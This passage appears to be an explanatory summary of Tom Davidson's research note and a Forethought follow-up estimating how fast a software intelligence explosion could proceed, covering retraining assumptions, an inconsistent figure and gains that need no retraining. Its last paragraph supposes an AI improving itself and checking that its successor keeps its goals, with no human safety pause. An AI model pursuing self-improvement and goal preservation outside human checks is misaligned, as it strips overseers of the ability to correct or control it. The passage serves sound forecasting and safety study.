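The spreadsheet also adds new training to the total the AI has already received, which is closer to continued training than to starting again from random weights. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil has made a version in which each model starts from scratch, but doesn't give its results.

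Davidson calls the work a rough research note and says he is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. Some of its figures are also inconsistent. The text describes a 100-fold increase in effective training after 200 days, but the accompanying table shows a 13-fold increase. A longer follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), includes a version with retraining, which doesn't change its main conclusion. It puts the probability at about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, but says the exact numbers rest partly on guesswork.

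Davidson makes an exception for improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts, better use of tools and cheaper ways to run a model. His model of retraining leaves these out, and he thinks large enough gains from them could allow very fast progress. An effective weight edit would belong in this group, because an AI could apply it in seconds. According to the follow-up, however, such improvements may have strongly diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same. The editing experiments are consistent with this, since most of the broader gains came from abilities the model already had.

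None of these estimates includes the time an AI would need to make sure its successor shared its goals. The follow-up explicitly assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. An AI that cared about its goals would have to pause to check in every cycle, and better software would shorten the training runs but not necessarily the checks.
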